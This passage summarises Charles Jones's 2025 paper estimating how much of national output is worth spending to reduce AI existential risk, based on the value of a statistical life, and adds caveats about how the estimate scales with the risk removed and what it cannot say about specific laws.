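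In his 2025 paper "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" Charles Jones starts from what Americans already pay to avoid ordinary dangers, which implies a value of roughly $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending about 5% of national output each year could be worthwhile. After accounting for the chance that the spending achieves little, Jones concludes that at least 1% of output a year is justified, even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

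This estimate covers safety spending in general, so it can't show whether a particular law is a good way to spend the money. It is also proportional to the risk that the spending removes. If that risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall from 5% of output to 0.5%. If a legislator took the 1% from an all-things-considered forecast that already assumed the law under discussion would pass, the calculation would omit the benefit of passing it.
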